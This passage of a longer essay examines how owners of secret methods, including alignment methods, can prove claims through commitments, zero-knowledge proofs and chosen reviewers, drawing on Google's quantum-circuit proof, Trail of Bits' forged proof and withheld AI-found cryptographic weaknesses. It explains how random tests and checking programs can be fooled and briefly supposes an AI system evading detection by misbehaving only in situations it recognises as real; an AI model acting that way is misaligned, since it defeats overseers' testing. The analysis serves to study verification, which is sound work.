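A commitment shows that a text existed by a certain date, but not that the text is any good or that its owner hasn't committed to others. A dishonest lender could commit to a generous goal and a selfish one on the same day, then reveal whichever suited it. The regulator would have to require a single commitment per system.

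A commitment could at least remove one reason for a group with a secret alignment method to publish early. If somebody else rediscovered the method, the group could open its commitment and prove that it had the method first.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Outsiders learn nothing about the text from a commitment until the owner opens it. With a zero-knowledge proof, the owner can convince them that a hidden text has some property without ever revealing the text.

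Suppose Ann has two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other green. Ben, who is colour-blind, doubts that they differ. He holds one in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, swaps the balls or doesn't, and shows them again. Ann has to say whether he swapped them.

If the balls differ in colour, Ann always answers correctly and Ben accepts. Cryptographers call this completeness, meaning that an honest prover can prove a true statement. If the balls are the same colour, Ann can only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. A proof that a cheat can almost never fake in this way is called sound. The proof is also zero-knowledge because Ben learns only that the balls differ, not which one is red.

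A recording of this game wouldn't convince anyone else, because Ann and Ben could have agreed on the swaps beforehand. A proof that strangers can check needs challenges that the prover can't choose. The usual solution, the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, derives the challenges from a hash of the prover's material, so the prover can't fix the material first and then pick convenient challenges.

Modern systems can prove statements about ordinary programs without revealing their private inputs. For example, a program might accept two private whole numbers larger than 1, multiply them and publish the result. If its owner proves that the program ran correctly and produced 8,633, outsiders know that the owner has two factors of that number, but the proof doesn't reveal that they are 89 and 97. Anyone could find these factors in a minute, but the factors of a number several hundred digits long could stay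 secret.

### How Google proved that it had the circuits

Google's quantum researchers used a proof of this kind for the circuits they withheld in March 2026, so that people wouldn't have to take their estimate on trust. Babbush and Neven point out that an unsupported estimate can amount to an attack on a cryptocurrency, because the currency's value depends partly on public confidence.

The team proved a narrower claim than the one it announced. It proved that it had circuits for point addition, not for the whole attack, and that they stayed within published limits on qubits, Toffoli gates and total operations. Each circuit was the private input to a public program, which worked in four steps.

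1. It computed the circuit's SHA-256 hash and published it together with the limits.
2. It used the circuit's own bytes to generate 9,024 random test inputs.
3. It simulated the circuit on each input and stopped with an error if any answer was wrong.
4. It counted the qubits, gates and operations and confirmed that they were within the limits.

Ordinary computers usually can't simulate large quantum circuits, but these circuits use only operations that an ordinary computer can simulate one input at a time. The second step serves the same purpose as Ben's swaps. If the team had chosen the inputs itself, it could have picked ones that a faulty circuit happened to get right. The inputs instead depend on the circuit, so changing a single gate changes all 9,024 of them.

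A tool called SP1 then proved that the program had run and finished without error. It recorded the state of a simulated processor at each of several billion steps, divided the record into pieces of about four million instructions, proved each piece correct and combined the proofs into one. A final stage shortened the proof and kept the circuit hidden.

That last stage relies on elliptic curves, so a quantum computer that could run the circuits could also forge the proof that they exist. Babbush and colleagues mention this irony. Any such proof is only as reliable as the cryptography it uses, and OpenAI and Anthropic didn't say which algorithms have the weaknesses they announced in December 2026.

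Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* points out that the proof covered one step of the attack, so it would not have caught a mistake in the rest. The estimate that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could carry out the attack also assumed hardware that nobody has built at that scale. The firm, which audits cryptographic software, complained more broadly that outsiders could no longer act as auditors. They could confirm the claim that Google had chosen to prove, but they couldn't study the design, improve it or look for errors that Google hadn't thought of. The firm considered Google very credible, but argued that people should judge a new practice by everyone who might use it.

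Even so, the firm advised its clients to design new systems with cryptography that resists quantum computers. Incomplete evidence was enough for that decision because acting on a premature warning would mean spending money on extra security, while ignoring a correct one could let attackers read the clients' data and forge their signatures.

### What random tests can miss

Google's program tested the circuit on 9,024 inputs out of an astronomically large number. If a circuit fails on a share e of all inputs, the chance that it passes n random tests is

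(1 − e)ⁿ

With n = 9,024, the results are:

| Share of inputs on which the circuit fails | Chance that it passes every test |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 1 in 2¹³⁰ |
| 0.1% | 0.0001 |
| 0.01% | 0.41 |
| 0.001% | 0.91 |

Google needed only the first row. Shor's algorithm tries many values at once and still works if a few of them are wrong, so a circuit that is right 99% of the time is enough for an attacker. Symbolic Software wanted a fuller argument about how errors build up over the attack's 28 additions. If each addition independently went wrong 1% of the time, all 28 would be right in about 0.99²⁸ ≈ 75% of cases. That would still be good enough for an attacker, who could run the machine again after a failed attempt.

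The lower rows of the table are the relevant ones for alignment. Suppose the loan system misleads 0.01% of borrowers. It would have a 41% chance of passing 9,024 random tests, and would then mislead about 100 people for every million it served. To have a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects a fraction e of cases, a tester needs roughly 3/e random inputs. That is 30,000 inputs for this fault, and three billion for one that affects one case in a billion.

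A dishonest owner can also retake the tests. When the test inputs come from a hash of the program, any harmless change to the program produces a new set. A program that fails on 0.1% of inputs has about a 1 in 8,300 chance of passing, so its owner could make small changes and run the tests privately until one version passed, which would take about 8,300 attempts on average. Babbush and colleagues chose 9,024 tests to rule this out for an error rate of 1%, where a cheat would need about 2¹³⁰ attempts, but that number of tests doesn't rule it out for rarer faults.

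Random tests are weakest against faults placed on purpose. A lender could write a rule that shows the urgent message only to borrowers who arrive through one advertisement. If the test inputs never include that advertisement, the tests will miss the rule, however many are run. A capable AI system might also evade detection by behaving badly only in rare situations that it recognised as real. Anyone trying to exploit the system will look for inputs that random testing is unlikely to reach.

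### A false proof that passed

In April 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published a proof that it had a much better circuit than Google's. Google's original checking software accepted the proof, but the circuit could not run on any quantum computer. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* compares the figures.

| Published limit | Google, fewest gates | Google, fewest qubits | False proof |
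|---|---|---|---|
| Logical qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates | 2.1 million | 2.7 million | 0 |
| Operations of all kinds | 17 million | 17 million | 8.3 million |

The proof correctly showed that the public program had run and approved a circuit, but the program should have rejected that circuit. Trail of Bits did not break the cryptography.

One flaw was in how the program read its input. The programmers had left out a check that the circuit's instructions were valid, presumably because every extra check makes a zero-knowledge proof take longer to produce. Given a carefully chosen invalid instruction, the program carried out a Toffoli gate without counting it. The circuit actually used about 6 million Toffoli gates, nearly three times as many as the Google design that used fewer.

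A second flaw made it much easier to build a circuit with few qubits. Much of the difficulty in designing these circuits is that a quantum computer can't simply erase an intermediate result. Google's program didn't check that a gate's inputs and output were different qubits, so Trail of Bits could use the same qubit for all three, which reset it to zero and let the firm use it again. The first working version needed 1,288 qubits, already fewer than one of Google's two circuits. The firm then reduced the number to 1,164 through legitimate improvements to the arithmetic.

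To demonstrate the flaw, Trail of Bits reported a point addition that used no Toffoli gates, which nobody would have believed. But the same flaw would have let it report any total. A forger who wanted to frighten people could have reported a believable improvement of 20%, and readers could not have told that proof from a real one.

Google corrected the program, and Babbush and colleagues issued a new version of their paper in mid-April. The flaws didn't affect Google's own circuits. But for two weeks, a proof that was supposed to work without readers having to trust the researchers had depended on a program that would approve something false.

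Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs change whom readers must trust. Readers no longer had to trust Google's experts on quantum circuits, but they had to trust the people who wrote the checking program, the compiler and the proof system. This attack also depended on how the compiler had arranged the finished program in memory, so reading the program's source code would not have been enough to understand it. The mistake resembles the worst tool bug that Fonseca and colleagues found, in which a verifier's companion program approved anything.

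The firm also credits Google with publishing a well-documented simulator and instructions for producing proofs, which it calls "the sole reason" it could find the flaws. If Google had kept the checking program private as well, the flaws would probably still be there. An alignment group should therefore keep the closed core as small as possible. It might have good reasons to hide a response model, but the program that checks the model has to be open, and somebody has to be willing to attack it.

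### Proving a theorem without showing the proof

A mathematical proof can cover every input, including the rare ones that random tests miss. Lean, a widely used proof assistant, lets a mathematician write a theorem and its proof in a formal language and then checks each step. An owner with a secret proof could therefore run Lean's checker as the public program and supply the proof as the private input. Outsiders would learn that

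there is some p such that check(T, p) = true

where T is the public theorem and p is the hidden proof.

Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh at Stanford built the first system of this kind for Lean, described in *zkPi* (2024). They wanted to help owners of secret programs, because a proof that a program is safe can reveal how the program works. Given four and a half minutes per theorem, zkPi could handle 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library but only 14.1% of those in mathlib, a much larger library of mathematics.

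zkPi uses a hand-built version of Lean's checker that leaves out several features of the language, including one that lets mathematicians treat different objects as equal. Four students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to remove these limits. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, took an existing checker that handles all of Lean and ran it inside SP1, the tool that Google had used. They timed it on three very simple theorems.

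| Theorem | Checking the proof in Lean | Proving that the check succeeded | Doing so in zero knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not not not A" implies "not A" | 0.0012 seconds | 12 seconds | 909 seconds |
| n + 0 = 0 + n | 0.0023 seconds | 105 seconds | 1,144 seconds |
| n + m = m + n | 0.0026 seconds | 120 seconds | 957 seconds |

It took 19 minutes to prove in secret that adding zero on the left is the same as adding it on the right. The resulting proof is only about 4 kilobytes, and anyone can verify it in less than a third of a second. The stage that hides the proof took most of the time, and it takes about 15 minutes however hard the theorem is. The other stage takes longer as the theorem grows, and Wang and colleagues expect it to become the main delay for larger theorems. A serious theorem about an AI system would depend on far more mathematics than any of these theorems.

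The students also wrote their own small proof language, which was faster, taking between 3 and 67 seconds on the same theorems. But it couldn't produce a zero-knowledge proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. They warn that a bug in the checker could let someone prove a false theorem, and cite what happened to Google.

*Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) extends the idea from theorems to model checking, in which a program examines the possible states of a system to see whether a formal property always holds. Such proofs will probably become faster to produce, since a year or two of engineering has often sped them up greatly. Speed isn't the main obstacle for alignment anyway, because an owner might be willing to spend a month of computing time on a proof that mattered.

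### Which parts of an alignment method could stay hidden?

Suppose the lender proves in zero knowledge that every message its loan system shows has an expected value of at least 5 "for the borrower". If the lender keeps the value function V hidden, outsiders learn only that the statement holds for some V. The lender might have used its own profit as V, which gives the urgent message a value of 6.6. The proof would then be valid even though borrowers who saw the urgent message would lose 2 on average.

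A hidden response model P causes the same problem. If the lender's P wrongly predicted that everyone chooses loan A, every message would score 10.

The proof is therefore meaningful only if outsiders can read the theorem and all the definitions and assumptions it uses. The owner can hide the steps of the proof and perhaps the program that the theorem describes. This helps if the hidden parts are the dangerous ones. For example, if a manipulator would learn most from a clever way of searching for the best message, the owner could keep the search method secret and still prove that each message meets a public standard. But the argument for secrecy is mostly about knowledge of what people value and how they react, and that knowledge is in V and P. A method like QACI, the formal goal that Leake and Persson worked on, is almost entirely a definition, so a zero-knowledge proof about it would require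 revealing nearly all of it.

A compromise for P combines all three devices. The lender first commits to its response model. Outsiders then choose new borrowers at random, show them messages and record which loans they take. Finally, the lender proves in zero knowledge that the committed model predicts, say, at least 75% of the borrowers' choices. The lender has to commit first because it could otherwise fit a model to the records. Publishing V and proving the accuracy of P in this way would rule out both of the tricks above.

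It would leave smaller ones. A model can be right about 75% of borrowers and consistently wrong about a minority, such as people who read the language badly, and the average would not reveal this. Outsiders would have to think of testing that group separately. They would also have to collect fresh records as people's reactions change. Rivals would benefit a little from each published score, because they would learn how accurate such a model can be.

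All of these proofs concern a file, but the borrower wants to know which program the lender's website is running. The lender could prove that one program has good properties and then use another. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, addresses this problem for language models. It produces a zero-knowledge proof that a particular model generated a particular reply, so an evaluator can confirm that the public is getting the model that passed the tests.

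Proving a large model's output takes a lot of computation, but no longer a prohibitive amount, judging by recent figures. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports results for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. Preparing the commitment to the model took about 39 minutes and had to be done only once. One specialised processor could then prove about 110 tokens, or fragments of words, per second. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Proving takes about 72 times as much work per processor as running the model normally, so a lender might prove a random sample of its messages, or only those that borrowers complain about.

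FlashProve seems designed to guard against faulty checkers. It includes a Lean proof that its protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge, and a slow Lean verifier that people can compare with the fast one. But it doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so someone still has to read the Lean statements and check.

An alignment method's owners would also be using a proof to reassure people, whereas Google used its proof to warn them. People who believed a false warning would have replaced their cryptography too early, but people who believed a false reassurance might stop watching what the system does. An alignment proof would therefore need stronger evidence behind it than Symbolic Software needed to advise its clients.

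Even with flawless software, a zero-knowledge proof can show only that a system meets its specification. The owner of the pill system could prove, without revealing its code, that no other choice of messages would get the patient to take more pills. But someone with medical knowledge would still have to judge whether the patient should take them.

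## Can chosen reviewers stand in for the public?

A doctor who read the pill system's goal could judge whether it is good for patients, something a zero-knowledge proof can't establish. Owners who won't publish a method can still show it to a few suitable people on agreed terms. Under this arrangement, called managed access, the public has to rely on reviewers it didn't choose.

### Terms of access

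Owners can invite reviewers or let people apply. A lender that sends invitations can pick people who are likely to approve of its loan system. If it takes applications instead, critics can put themselves forward, though somebody still has to decide who qualifies.

Reviewers may get permission to run the method, read it or copy it. A reviewer who can only run the loan system can describe imaginary borrowers to it and see which message each one gets. She would probably miss a rule tied to a single advertisement, but she could find it if she were also allowed to read the program. With a copy, she could also run millions of tests on her own computers, but a thief could then steal the method from her as well as from the lender.

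Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for its model Claude Mythos Preview, mainly lets organisations use the model. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reports that the programme grew to around 200 organisations, including NATO, and found more than 10,000 serious software flaws within weeks. Using the model is enough to find flaws in software, but someone looking for flaws in the model itself would need to see more.

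Every reviewer is also one more person who could let the secret out. In the earlier model, a method that outsiders had a 1% monthly chance of rediscovering, and that twenty staff each had a 1% monthly chance of leaking, stayed secret for about 4.8 months on average. With five reviewers who are as likely to leak as the staff, that becomes

1/(0.01 + 25 × 0.01) ≈ 3.8 months

The owners could reduce the risk by making reviewers read the method in a locked room without taking notes, but reviewers would then find fewer mistakes.

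The contract also determines what reviewers may say afterwards and who pays them. A reviewer who depends on the lender for next year's work has a reason to soften her criticism of this year's system, even if the contract lets her publish freely.

### Tiered access to biosecurity data

Biologists have one of the most developed schemes. Companies that make DNA to order use software to spot dangerous requests. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) showed that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that this software often missed them. The software's makers issued fixes before the paper came out, but about 3% of the designs judged most likely to work still got through. The paper describes the problem and the remedy but leaves out the data and code that would most help someone evade screening.

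The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, holds the missing material, sorted into tiers by how dangerous it could be. Applicants state their identity, institution and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts then decides whether they are legitimate researchers with a relevant purpose, and those it approves sign an agreement that limits what they may pass on. The plan allows material to be released once the risk has fallen, and another organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft, where several of the researchers work, funded the arrangement with an endowment.

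A scientist who doubts the paper can therefore apply to someone other than its authors. The endowment also means IBBIS doesn't have to please Microsoft every year to keep the archive open. But a committee that looks for respectable institutions may turn away a gifted amateur, and an approved reader who finds a mistake may be unable to publish the evidence for it.

A lender could deposit its response model with a similar custodian. A consumer organisation could then apply to read it without asking the lender, and the custodian could refuse a rival lender that wanted to copy it.

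### The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld

OpenAI and Anthropic relied on a much smaller group of readers for the cryptographic weaknesses they announced on 5 December 2026. Their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, so the remedy is to move to algorithms based on different mathematics. The companies said in a joint statement that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld both their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They offered no zero-knowledge proof like the one Google had published for its circuits.

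*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that officials had known for months about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation about it in private talks that began in the summer. The companies hadn't broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and some intelligence officials feared that China would steal it.

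The New York Times had already reported part of this. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says the agency also wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed the report at the time, and VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had paused. In a joint statement two days later, OpenAI and Anthropic argued that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took the statement as apparent confirmation that the companies' tests were continuing.

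The public first heard from the government on 2 December. The NSA described a "significant threat" and urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses as AI and quantum computing threaten encryption* reports that the NSA and two other agencies also said in a joint statement that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The agencies didn't name the affected algorithms.

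### What the British confirmation is worth

On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid." *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) adds that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse wouldn't identify the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. He referred journalists to the NSA for questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret.

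Whitehouse doesn't seem to have explained how the NCSC knew that the discovery was valid. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the agency where Ellis and Cocks worked out public-key cryptography, so it can probably call on people able to check the mathematics. Two agencies have examined the claim if the NCSC did its own check, but only one has if Whitehouse was passing on the NSA's judgement.

Suppose an outsider starts by giving the claim a 50% chance of being true. An agency that checks it always confirms a true claim, and wrongly confirms a false one 10% of the time. The probability that the claim is true is then

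after one check: 1/(1 + 0.1) ≈ 91%

after two independent checks: 1/(1 + 0.1²) ≈ 99%

If the second agency just repeats the first, the figure stays at 91%. Either way, it is reasonable to believe a real weakness exists, especially since two rival companies separately reported finding weaknesses.

The urgency of the problem is much harder to judge. OpenAI and Anthropic moved the deadline for their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. The NCSC kept its target of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, and CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that Whitehouse considered its timetable sufficient. The companies may be able to move faster than a hospital or a power station, or they may know more than the NCSC does. The confirmation doesn't help an outsider decide between these explanations.

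Outsiders tried to fill in the missing information. Gongora reports in *Digital security* that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and said AI companies had briefed him, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. But the Financial Times reported that the findings didn't break RSA-2048, a widely used version of RSA.

Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, looked instead at what the NSA still recommended. The agency told operators who couldn't yet switch to fall back on a list of algorithms it had approved in 2015. Wang inferred that those were still safe for now, and that the problem was with shorter elliptic-curve keys missing from the list. The NSA could hardly have avoided giving this kind of clue, because attackers can work out where to look from any advice on what defenders should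 stop using.

Wang went further and suspected that the NSA had known about the weakness since at least 2015 and was admitting it only because AI could now find it. This is speculation, and it conflicts with Whitehouse's description of the discovery as new. But after Dual_EC, the random number generator with an apparent NSA back door, the suspicion isn't absurd. Intelligence agencies read other people's messages as well as protecting their own country's, so they may be the best-qualified reviewers of a broken cipher and also have the most reason to conceal its weakness.

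MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that in late November two members of Congress also sought access, requesting a classified briefing from the companies and several agencies. Such a briefing could let them check how the agencies were handling the matter, though few politicians could check the mathematics.

### Reviewers whose work others could check

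Anthropic published a different set of cryptographic results that same week. Its four papers concerned lattices, the many-dimensional grids of points that underlie two of the new post-quantum standards. One paper gave a quantum attack that is faster in theory than earlier ones, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. Anthropic first shared the results privately with cryptographers on 16 November, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. The papers came out on 30 November, together with an assessment by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 researchers.

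The panel found that the attack fell far short of threatening the standards. In ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, panel member Vadim Lyubashevsky said that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations wouldn't be nearly enough. Lyubashevsky works at IBM, which developed the algorithms behind both standards, and so had some reason to hope they would survive. Other members have ties to cryptocurrency firms, though The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) notes that all the members serve in a personal capacity. These interests mattered less because anyone could read the papers and look for a mistake. Researchers at Cloudflare published their own analysis a day later and also judged the attack far out of reach.

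The two weeks of private review still caused alarm. An Anthropic engineer posted a link to the panel's website on 29 November. The post had 1.9 million views by midday, and many people assumed a disaster was coming. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) admires the panel but notes the irony that a body set up to give calm advice had fed the rumours.

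In one leak, the cryptocurrency founder Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been told about Anthropic's paper, published a hash commitment to its title but failed to add a random number. Somebody had recovered the title from the hash by the next morning, according to thezvi's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer with an advance copy of the paper, decided to tell the public that Bitcoin and Ethereum were safe. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Kobeissi later asked why this had been left to "random folks like me". The mathematician Elliot Glazer said it was shameful to keep a harmless paper secret for weeks. Owners who arrange a private review could avoid some of this by agreeing beforehand who will speak if rumours start.

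Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, was more sympathetic to the companies. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomed closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and academic cryptographers. She considered careful disclosure essential when a discovery could threaten systems in use, particularly if people need time to repair them. But she distinguished this from slowing the research itself, because cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open study and attack. (She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses.)

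OpenAI and Anthropic cited her the next day to defend continuing their research. Her argument also supports withholding an attack while people replace the affected systems. It gives less support to keeping the method secret afterwards, when other researchers could learn from it.

Other cryptographers wanted more than the finished results. Chris Peikert, a member of the panel, asked AI companies to give academics their strongest models, enough computing time to test them, and reports of attacks that failed. The panel also asked the companies to detail what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort each attempt had taken. If a company reports only its successes, outsiders don't know whether it tried and failed to break the ciphers it doesn't mention.

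Reviewers also need time. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that the company published openly in July 2026 because neither affected systems in use. One cut the estimated effort of breaking the smallest version of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, by a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the American standards process the next day. The other was an attack on a weakened version of AES, a standard cipher. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* reports that Claude developed the AES attack in about a week, and that two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct. At that rate, a panel would need about eight full-time researchers to keep up with one model producing one such result every week.

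### METR at Anthropic

The evaluator METR's review of Anthropic's rate of progress is closer to what an alignment group might arrange. Anthropic removed much of the evidence before publication, so readers have weaker evidence than METR had and can't fully check its reasoning.

Withholding evidence from readers is less of a problem if a reviewer outside the company has seen it. METR could assess the redacted material and decide whether it supported the conclusion, so readers have to trust METR's judgement but not Anthropic's summary. They still have to trust that Anthropic gave METR a fair selection of its data.

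Evaluators learn from talking to staff as well as from files, and a dispute at OpenAI shows that it can be hard to agree on how staff may communicate with them. OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported that all three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

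Outsiders couldn't tell from these two accounts what she had shared or which rule she had broken, if any. A company that gives reviewers confidential material needs rules about it, and employees can break them while meaning well. But if staff believe they could lose their jobs for answering frankly, reviewers will learn mostly what managers choose to send. The terms of a review should specify what employees may tell reviewers and protect those who stay within that limit.

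### Academics who reviewed MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy was deciding whether to fund MIRI, an alignment institute in Berkeley. It asked outside academics and its own technical advisers to review some of MIRI's papers. The reviewers considered how good the mathematics was and whether it would help make advanced AI safer.

The verdict was lukewarm. In its account of the grant, Open Philanthropy compared the work under review to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. It also had strong reservations about whether the research was relevant, but gave MIRI $500,000.

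MIRI's most effective reply was another paper, *Logical Induction*, which appeared that September. It describes a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. A highly regarded machine learning researcher reviewed it very favourably. In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years and gave that review as one of its reasons.

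The funder chose the reviewers, so MIRI couldn't pick friendly ones, and the unflattering verdict became public. Readers who disagreed could read the same papers. But the academics were anonymous, which made it easier for them to be blunt but also made conflicts of interest harder for others to spot. The verdict can also depend heavily on who the reviewers are. Before the second grant, one enthusiastic expert helped change the funder's mind about work that others had found unimpressive. After MIRI made most of its research private in 2018, a funder could repeat such a review only with MIRI's permission.

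### When is a panel credible?

These reviews differed in who did the choosing and in how much the public could check.

| Review | Who admitted the reviewers | What they could read | What the public could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC on the withheld weaknesses | The US government | Not disclosed | A statement that the discovery is new and valid |
| CIRG on the lattice papers | Anthropic, for the early drafts | The papers, but not all the failed attempts | The papers and the panel's assessment |
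| METR on Anthropic | Anthropic | The evidence before Anthropic's redactions | The conclusions and part of the evidence |
| Academics on MIRI | Open Philanthropy | Published papers | The same papers and the funder's account |

Reviewers' independence matters most when the public can read little or nothing of the method. Lyubashevsky's job at IBM is a minor concern when hundreds of cryptographers can check the same paper, but it would be a serious one if they had only the panel's word. For a closed method, somebody other than the owner should choose the reviewers and control their pay, and the reviewers should disclose their interests. At least one reviewer should want the method to fail. In the loan example, that could be someone who works for borrowers and has seen how lenders mislead them.

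The panel also needs to read everything its verdict depends on. A reviewer who sees only the loan system's goal can judge whether the goal is fair, but can't tell whether the response model predicts borrowers' choices correctly or whether the program uses that goal at all. The panel should also see earlier versions and failed tests, because a method that passed on the tenth attempt deserves less confidence than one that passed on the first.

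Reviewers must be free to publish a negative verdict, or the owner can keep hiring panels until one approves. Suppose each panel independently has an 80% chance of catching a serious flaw. A flawed method gets past a single panel 20% of the time. If the owner can bury bad reviews, the chance that at least one of n panels approves it is

1 − 0.8ⁿ

If each panel independently has a 20% chance of reporting favourably, the chance of at least one favourable report is 49% with three panels and 67% with five. The public would see one favourable report in either case. Naming the panel before it starts work would make a missing report obvious, though in the cryptographic case an early announcement also started rumours.

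Finally, the panel should list what it did not see and, separately, what it saw but had to leave out of the report. Readers of METR's review know that evidence is missing, which is a good start. In a full list, the panel could also describe each missing item in general terms, such as "the response model's predictions for borrowers under 25", and say whether its conclusion would stand without that item. Readers could then compare the panel's confidence with its evidence, and an attacker would learn little from the list.

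Even a panel that meets all these conditions leaves out people who might find flaws but whom nobody thought to invite. The Dutch researchers who took apart a police radio chose their own target, and Trail of Bits fooled Google's checking program without being appointed to review it. Owners of a closed method can reach some of these people by accepting applications, as IBBIS does, and by publishing every part that doesn't need protection. They can't reach all of them, because outsiders often discover that a design is worth attacking only after they start reading it.

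## Who should decide what to withhold, and by what procedure?

Somebody has to decide what belongs in a closed core before its owners can show it to reviewers. Usually the inventors decide, alone and in private. They know the method best, but they can also gain from secrecy in ways unrelated to misuse.

### Why inventors are poor judges of their own secrets

Secrecy stops rivals from copying a method, but it also hides the mistakes in weak work. Outsiders can't tell whether a lender is hiding its response model because someone could turn it against borrowers or because it predicts badly.

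In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) suggested that AI researchers might sometimes need to delay or withhold results for security reasons. But they warned against citing misuse as "an excuse" for more secrecy than necessary when the real motive is competition. They wrote that researchers who withheld AI results at the time usually did so to protect intellectual property. They wanted anyone who adopted new restrictions to give their reasons publicly so that others could judge them.

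OpenAI gave a reason for holding back the full GPT-2 in 2019, but not everyone believed it. Calling a model too dangerous to release also implies that it works very well, and *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) cites a critic who suspected that the company was trying to create hype.

Google DeepMind's reported motives were more openly commercial. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports that seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting of papers to the Financial Times in 2025. An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) mentions a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that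 the company held back work that made its own models look weak and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, both of which users of either company's models might have wanted to read.

An honest owner can also misjudge what to withhold. In the earlier calculation, secrecy did more harm than good whenever s, the yearly harm from mistakes that outsiders would have caught, exceeded u, the yearly harm that secrecy prevented. Suppose u is 2 and s is 3, but secrecy also brings the owner 4 a year in extra sales, while borrowers bear most of s. The owner then profits from a secret that leaves other people worse off, and may sincerely believe that caution was the reason for keeping it.

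### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that even well-meaning groups will publish too much if each acts on its own judgement, so removing the profit motive wouldn't solve this problem.

Suppose five groups have the same method, and publishing it would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1. None of them knows this figure. Each makes its own estimate, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. A group therefore publishes by mistake only if its error is greater than 1, which has a probability of 0.16. The chance that at least one group publishes is

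1 − (1 − 0.16)⁵ ≈ 0.58

At least one group will probably publish the method, although each had an 84% chance of deciding correctly. With ten groups, the chance of publication rises to 82%. No group in this example is selfish or biased towards publishing. The most optimistic group decides for everyone, and it is likely to have made the largest mistake.

The hydrogen bomb may be a real case. Until the late 1970s, only four governments seem to have known how the bomb worked, and all four kept it secret. Staff at an American magazine, the *Progressive*, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy kept the public out of decisions about the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether publishing it was a mistake.

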